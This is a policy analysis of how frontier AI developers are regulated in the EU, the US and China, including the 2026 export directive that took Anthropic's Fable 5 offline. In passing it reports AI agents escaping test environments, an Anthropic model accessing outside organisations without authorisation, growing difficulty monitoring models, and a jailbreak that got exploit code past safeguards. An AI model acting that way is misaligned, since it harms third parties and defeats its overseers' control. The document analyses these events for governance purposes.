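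Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires providers of these models to test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the models and the hardware they run on.

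A provider can rely on the code to show that it has met these duties. One that has not signed must instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. A company can also mix the two routes, as xAI did by signing only the chapter on safety and security.

Companies that sign the code mainly have less to explain to the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office concentrates on whether signatories keep to the code. Non-signatories have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing their measures with the code's. They may also get more requests for information and access to their models, because the office knows less about what they do.

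The gap analysis means that even companies that rejected the code are assessed against it. A non-signatory can choose different measures, but it will probably have to explain why they are as good as the code's. Signatories do not get a full safe harbour. A company gets a legal presumption of compliance only if it follows a European harmonised standard, which is a formal technical standard written at the Commission's request.

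### The Commission's powers

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act set out the Commission's powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
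| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access that can extend to source code | Existing information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request steps to comply, measures to reduce risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Before requesting risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

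A company can be fined for breaching its duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a measure. So although Article 93 uses the word "requests", a company that ignores one risks a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A firm with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

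The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law.

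Most auditors who have a developer's consent get much less access than the Commission can get when it evaluates a model. The Commission's access is closer to AAL-3, the second-highest of Brundage and colleagues' levels, but its evaluation concerns a particular model, while an AAL-3 audit covers the whole company.

### How the process could run for Meta

Little is publicly known about how Meta, the best-known company to refuse the code, is complying with the Act. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Meta did not immediately answer in August 2026 when asked whether the Commission had sent it a request for information, and neither did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Mistral.

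Suppose Meta offers Europeans a new model that exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. Meta would have to notify the Commission and explain its safety measures. Suppose also that only Meta's own staff have tested the model for hacking ability, whereas the code generally calls for independent outside evaluators too. Meta's gap analysis would have to argue that its own testing is adequate.

The AI Office would probably start with a "technical compliance dialogue", which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as a first tool of choice. The office could formally request documents if Meta's answers left doubts, and evaluate the model itself if the documents were insufficient. If the evaluation showed that the model could help criminals break into hospital networks and that its safeguards were easy to bypass, the Commission could ask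 Meta to strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model.

Meta could try to settle the matter by offering commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make such commitments binding and close the case. Meta would then be more tightly bound than a signatory, which can withdraw from the code at any time.

If Meta did nothing, the Commission would send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the largest possible fine would be about $6 billion. The EU's Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

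Meta could not at any point in this process decline the Act's duties and keep the model on the EU market. Refusing to sign the code only lets it propose its own way of meeting them. However, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

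The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from them that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he saw the requests from the recipients' side.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered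 informal questions.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said some providers got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) likewise reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal talks with the AI Office.

Although OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking to the AI Office, both had received requests about the summer's safety incidents by mid-October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

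In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

So far the Commission has publicly asked questions and issued warnings. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU, in an open letter that Uuk reported in late November, to follow up the requests with its stronger powers if necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves,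 and asked the EU to build capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A unit of this size can read the answers of a few leading developers, but it would struggle to evaluate several companies' models in depth at once.

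The office has sources of information besides the companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a channel for businesses to report the provider of a model they build on. These could be especially useful against a non-signatory, whose practices the office knows less about.

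### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as the company putting it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports his view, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market.

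An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act in the testing phase. But the official said the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

Article 55 gives the Commission another argument, because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. This should help when the model is already on sale and the company is testing a new agent built on it. It helps much less with a model that has never been on the market, because the duty applies only to models that meet the Act's definition. The lawyers' reading seems stronger in that case, though no court has decided the question.

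The answer also matters for companies that use their models only internally. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reads the exemption as ending once a model is deployed, even if only inside the company. On that reading, the Act could cover a model that staff already use for everyday work. Apollo acknowledges some uncertainty, because the Act refers to "placing on the market" for general-purpose models and does not mention putting them into service. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some internal uses, such as those essential to a service the company sells. A company that used its model only for its own research and sold nothing in Europe would have a good case that the Act does not apply to it.

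Even if the official's theory is right, it applies only after a model has escaped. The AI Office is trying to act earlier. Its first requests asked providers of the most advanced models whether they run them in environments the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A provider with a systemic-risk model on the EU market has to answer questions relevant to its compliance, but a provider with no model there could argue that it does not have to.

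### Have non-signatories been treated differently?

The Commission's stated policy treats signatories and non-signatories differently, but there is little public evidence that it has done so in practice. Its first security requests went mainly to companies outside its informal talks. Some of these companies may not have signed the code, but absence from the talks doesn't show that a company refused to sign. Missing summaries and unanswered questions triggered the copyright requests, and neither depends on whether a company signed.

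The most detailed questions made public went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the code in full. Serious incidents therefore seem to have attracted more attention than a refusal to sign. Meta may have received a long list of questions too, but neither the company nor the Commission has said so. If non-signatories face no more scrutiny than signatories, other companies will have less reason to sign when the code is next updated.

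### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois impose duties directly on developers above a certain size, without using a voluntary code. The table compares their laws with the EU's rules for systemic-risk models.

| Law | Start | Who has the fullest duties | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Providers of systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations, with no minimum revenue | Not required by the Act itself |
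| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Every year from 2028 |

A developer that meets the thresholds cannot opt out of any of these laws. Under SB 53, it must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It can largely decide what the framework says, but the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation if it breaks that framework. SB 53 thus makes a voluntary promise enforceable, which addresses part of the compliance gap. But the fine is small for a large company. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue, compared with the EU's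 maximum of 3%.

New York also requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois goes furthest on assurance. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. From 2028, these developers would need an audit even if they had declined every voluntary one. As with the September accord, the value of these audits will depend on how deeply the auditors have to look.

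California's SB 53 may cover internal models more easily than EU law does. It requires large frontier developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, but it does not let officials enter the company and test those models.

Some capable developers fall below the thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per token (a fragment of text) for each parameter the model uses to process it, so a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just under the EU's line for presuming systemic risk and less than a tenth of California's threshold. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with that much compute, only the EU could still apply its fullest duties, by designating the model individually.

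The revenue threshold also leaves out any start-up that spends billions of dollars of investors' money on training but has almost no sales. Under SB 53 it would have some duties, such as reporting critical incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework. A company like Safe Superintelligence could stay in this position for years. The threshold is a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of what their models can do.

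### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law requiring assurance from frontier developers. On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, opponents in Congress blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Members have since made three major proposals, which the news site Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Google has proposed a standards body called FARO.

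| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Could a developer still decline? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Board bill | Blocked on 29 September | Yes, because it never became law |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Not passed | It would have no binding federal safety standards to meet, but the government could block its model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Not passed | Only by not releasing an advanced model, since release would need approval |
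| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | No, because government evaluators would work inside AI companies |
| FARO (Google) | Proposal by a company | Yes, unless a statute required developers to follow its standards |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most about developers that stay outside a voluntary code. Evaluators working inside the company could see unreleased models, which an approval rule like the MONITOR Act's might miss. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

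As a private body, FARO would have no authority over a company that never joined. American securities law solves this problem by requiring most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, a private body that the government oversees. If Congress gave FARO that kind of backing, developers could no longer stay out.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, so these bills may have a better chance. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

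### Cost, capture and withheld products

Critics of binding rules worry about their cost, especially for small firms. The state laws largely avoid this problem by applying their fullest duties only to companies with revenue over $500 million. The objection is stronger in Europe, where a small provider of a systemic-risk model has the same basic duties as Google. Even there, compliance costs little compared with training the model, as do audits.

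A more serious worry is capture, in which regulated companies come to control the rule. A non-signatory in Europe has to compare its measures with a code that other companies have accepted, and the Commission says it will share updates with the signatories for their consideration. A standards body designed by Google could favour methods that Google already uses. Regulators also depend on large developers for much of their information. The AI Office's dialogues are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they lead to real improvements or to leniency. Publishing summaries with trade secrets removed would help. Capture is a problem for voluntary regimes too, and Meta's chief executive drafted the September accord himself. A statute at least gives courts and legislators a way to correct the rule.

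Companies can also avoid a law by withholding products from the places where it applies. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of what it called the unpredictable regulatory environment. The licences later issued for the models excluded companies and individuals based there. Meta's main concern at the time was reportedly data protection law rather than the AI Act, but a developer could respond to the Act in the same way.

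Whether a developer complies or leaves the European market depends on how much that market is worth to it. Suppose compliance costs a developer $50 million a year. If it earns $600 million a year in profit from European customers, it will comply. If it gives its model away and earns only $20 million a year from Europeans, it may prefer to leave. The possible fine matters too. The Commission calculates the maximum from a company's whole turnover, so Meta's advertising revenue counts even if its model earns nothing. This makes the rule hard for Meta to ignore, but it also gives Meta more reason to withhold a minor model from Europe.

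When a company withholds a model from Europe, Europeans lose a useful product and are only partly safer, because an agent running on American computers can still attack a European network. Withholding is harder in the United States, where several leading developers have their headquarters and most of their staff in California. They could stop selling there, but moving their research out of the state would be much more disruptive.

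## What can stop a firm that moves faster than the checks?

A developer can accept every check that applies to it and still develop new models faster than the checks can keep up. Illinois will require an independent audit once a year, but a company that passes in January could be selling a far more capable model by June.

### How far models advance between checks

The evaluator METR measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

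If this trend holds, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. The table applies that formula to several checks and deadlines.

| Interval | Example | Growth in time horizon | 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | New York's deadline for reporting an incident | 2% | 27.5 hours |
| 15 days | California's deadline for reporting an incident | 10% | 30 hours |
| 30 days | Federal review before release | 21% | 33 hours |
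| 90 days | The same review in an earlier draft | 77% | 48 hours |
| 12 months | Gap between annual audits | About 10 times | 270 hours |
| 18 months | Wait before most SAFE AI Act measures would start | 32 times | 860 hours |

Twenty-seven hours is less than one working week, and 270 hours is nearly seven. If an auditor found that a company's best model could not carry out a month-long cyberattack, that finding might not hold a year later.

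Rival models, or the developer's own next model, might advance by roughly 21% during a 30-day review, while the model under review stays the same. The tenfold growth between annual audits is more worrying, because a company could release several models in that time without an auditor looking at any of them.

The growth figures depend on the doubling time, which seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so time horizons would grow by a factor of about 8 to 13 each year. The horizons are less certain, and one kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't mean ten times the danger. METR's tasks are mostly software, and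 risks in biology may not follow the same curve.

### Testing time and release dates

Even the lightest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe take a few weeks to a few months, and developers release new models at about the same interval. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 roughly two months after GLM-5.2, so a three-month audit of GLM-5.2 that began on its release day would have ended after Z.ai had replaced it. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July 2026, and by September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing GPT-6 Astra.

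Competition also shortens the tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate models, compared with months for earlier ones. Even a 30-day review could miss dangerous capabilities. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some came to light only two months into the work.

Some companies have released a model before its safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. The company said the first version was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments. They may well have run the tests on time, but nobody outside could examine the results until the model cards came out, when people were already using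 the models. California's SB 53 now requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model.

### Internal use and young firms

A developer can use a model internally for months before it sells it. In that time the model can help build its successor, and it can also escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A review that starts 30 days before release comes too late for either.

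Outsiders rarely see this stage. An exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where the redactions mattered, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When a company declines to take part, the public doesn't get even this partial account.

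A young firm can also grow large before revenue-based rules apply to it. SB 53, for example, counts a developer's revenue in the preceding calendar year. Suppose a start-up releases its first product in January and earns $2 billion by December. It had no revenue the year before, so it does not have to publish a safety framework until the following January. By then, the frontier would have advanced by a factor of ten. A threshold that also counted spending on training would cover such a firm sooner.

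### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual hacking ability. The order set up a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary review for the models that score highest.

The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the benchmark. Its director decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting White House officials, the Pentagon and the federal cybersecurity agency, and a developer cannot opt out of the designation. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts this process with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria are public. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA uses a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

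A developer can decline the review. If it takes part, it gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials help choose those partners. An unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The shorter review is less of a burden on developers, which should encourage participation, but it gives testers a third of the time.

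The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns that gaps could open if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was weak at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not count as a covered model.

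The White House said it had finished the framework for these reviews on 1 August, but did not publish it. On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not even know which models it covered. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

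Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that keeping the framework secret benefits the largest companies, which have read the rules. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A new firm cannot sensibly decide whether to join a scheme whose terms it has not seen, and some outsiders may stay out for that reason alone.

### The export-control directive against Anthropic

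On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes weeks of testing before the launch, in which the US government, UK AISI and private testers tried to break Fable's safeguards.

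Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Accounts of the next few days differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness.

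At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. They take effect at once, without public consultation, and BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

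Anthropic now needed a licence before it let any foreign person use either model anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Americans could still use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Within hours the company switched off both models for everyone.

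In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was again available to approved American organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating with officials about its other partners.

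Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier in between, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also rejects harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to work alongside the government's testers.

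Anthropic also gave the task in Amazon's report to other models and says that all of them could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government spent two and a half weeks blocking something that people could get elsewhere. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but he did not say what it found.

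### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to the model, which it had already shown to officials for a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. CAISI ran further tests, officials approved a wide release on 7 July, and the public got the model two days later.

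The request delayed general access by 13 days. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had made changes during the talks but did not say what they were. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much the delay improved safety.

No formal order compelled OpenAI to accept the limit. It had just seen the government shut down the best models of its rival Anthropic, which may well have influenced its answer. But the directive to Anthropic cannot explain the whole episode, because OpenAI had begun showing GPT-5.6 to officials before Anthropic received it.

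### Was the directive lawful?

The Commerce Department clearly has power over technology exports, but it is harder to say whether a person abroad who asks a chatbot a question and reads the answer has received an export.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the government's authority at least plausible. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working attack code might fit that definition. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

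Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of doing this. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking ability give the government some factual basis for its fear of foreign military intelligence.

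The arguments on the other side are stronger, at least for ordinary users. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS issued advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests members thought it had none. The treatment of object code, the machine-readable form of a program, weakens the distillation argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country.

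The breadth of the directive is another weakness. The military-intelligence rule applies to a list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered Canadians as well as Russians. In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters, unlike licences, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That explains the department's usual practice, but it does not settle what the Act requires.

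A narrower directive would have been easier to defend. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights best, but customers never receive Fable's weights, so controlling the weights would have affected only some of Anthropic's staff, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic complied and negotiated. An emergency order can easily escape review this way because the company it affects wants its product back sooner than a judge can rule.

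### Emergency power or licensing without rules?

The directive showed that the US government can take a widely used model offline in one evening. Under the ordinary EU procedure, a provider gets at least 21 days just to reply to preliminary findings. The US government's speed matters if a model is already helping people attack hospitals or banks.

The episode also gave the voluntary regime some force. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers now realise it could use them on a company that skips the voluntary review.

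The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* criticises that answer, arguing that a programme is voluntary in name only when the government punishes companies that turn down its requests. A statutory licensing system would normally have published standards, a set procedure and a right of appeal, but the de facto system has none of these. The think tank imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing the Democrats, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

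The Center for American Progress has long opposed the administration, and these examples are hypothetical, but less partisan observers share its main complaint. Rozenshtein called the directive a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts" and pointed out that it came while Anthropic was fighting its Pentagon blacklisting in court. That history makes it hard to rule out a grudge as the motive, and without published criteria the government has no good way to show otherwise.

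The two camps agree that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said so in its statement of 12 June, and Amodei had written earlier that month that the government should have the power to block a model after a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. Anthropic wants a process set by statute.

The directive worked quickly, but it is only a limited remedy for the participation gap. It worked because Anthropic is an American company that obeys the law and runs its models on computers it controls. If a developer had used a model only internally, the directive would have done little beyond keeping foreign employees away from it.

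It also fell on a company that had let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A developer deciding whether to join will notice that taking part did not protect Anthropic. So although Kessler's warning makes it riskier to stay out, developers now have less to gain by joining.

### Slower tools with published rules

Continuous auditing deals most directly with the timing problem. An auditor could return whenever the time horizon of a company's best model had grown by half, instead of once a year. At the doubling time METR reports, that would be about every two months. Six of the lightest audits a year would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Time is the tighter limit, since one audit might not be finished before the next was due.

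A better arrangement would keep evaluators inside the company to run a standard set of tests on every new version and investigate further when the results changed. Anthropic has let evaluators in on roughly these terms. The SAFE AI Act would require other companies to do the same, but if the same trend continued, the time horizon would be 32 times as long by the time most of the Act's measures began.

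Staged release limits the damage from flaws that the tests miss. If a flaw appears while 20 companies have access, the developer can fix it before millions of people can exploit it. Defenders also get time to use the model to repair their software before attackers have it. But early access is commercially valuable, so it matters who chooses the first users. Officials approved the GPT-5.6 partners without published criteria. A rule that set the criteria and an end date in advance would keep most of the safety benefit and leave less room for favouritism.

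Deadlines for reporting incidents are cheap and predictable, but they apply only after an incident has happened. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so it would have ended before a 72-hour report was due. Prompt reports are more useful for deciding whether the next model should go ahead than for stopping an incident in progress.

The government still needs a way to stop a release in an emergency. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. One possible version would let the Commerce Department stop a release immediately, but require it to give the company the technical evidence for its decision within two days and persuade a judge if it wanted to extend the halt beyond 14 days. Fourteen days is already the usual limit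 when a federal court issues a restraining order without hearing the other side.

Under that rule, Fable 5 would have gone offline just as quickly. Anthropic would have had the evidence in writing by 14 June, and Commerce would have had to defend its case in court by 26 June, the day it allowed a partial return. A judge might struggle with the technical evidence, some of it classified, but could hear it in private and appoint an independent expert. The law would also have to stop officials from issuing repeated 14-day orders on the same evidence.

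A judge would need a standard to apply. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting one for jailbreaks. It scores a technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low for added capability because weaker models could do the same. Companies should not set the standard for their own products alone, and this one does not cover agents that escape from a test, but it would give both sides specific criteria to argue about.

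Officials cannot order a company to stop using a model they do not know exists. So developers would have to notify the government when an internal model passed a set level of capability, before staff began to rely on it. The risk summaries that California receives under SB 53 are a start, but the law gives the state no power to order a company to stop using a model.

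## What can reach foreign developers and models already published?

An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline would not work on Z.ai, because the company is in Beijing and people around the world already have copies of its GLM-5.3 on their computers. A foreign government that wants Z.ai to accept an assessment has to use something the company needs, such as customers or chips, as leverage, or persuade the Chinese government to require the assessment.

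### What China already requires

DeepSeek has joined none of the voluntary regimes described so far, but it faces compulsory checks in China. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to assess the security of any service that could influence public opinion and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

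A technical standard sets pass marks. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it ought to refuse. No American law sets such a pass mark. But the tests mostly concern political content, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. The standard treats help with malware or biological weapons as a longer-term concern, so a model could pass and still be good at breaking into hospital networks.

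Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible mark and another in the file's metadata. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, CAC took enforcement action against more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and AI agents. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks but leaves the details to later rules.

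The registration rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Uploading weights for foreigners to download is not such a service, so the checks may not apply to the version that most worries other governments.

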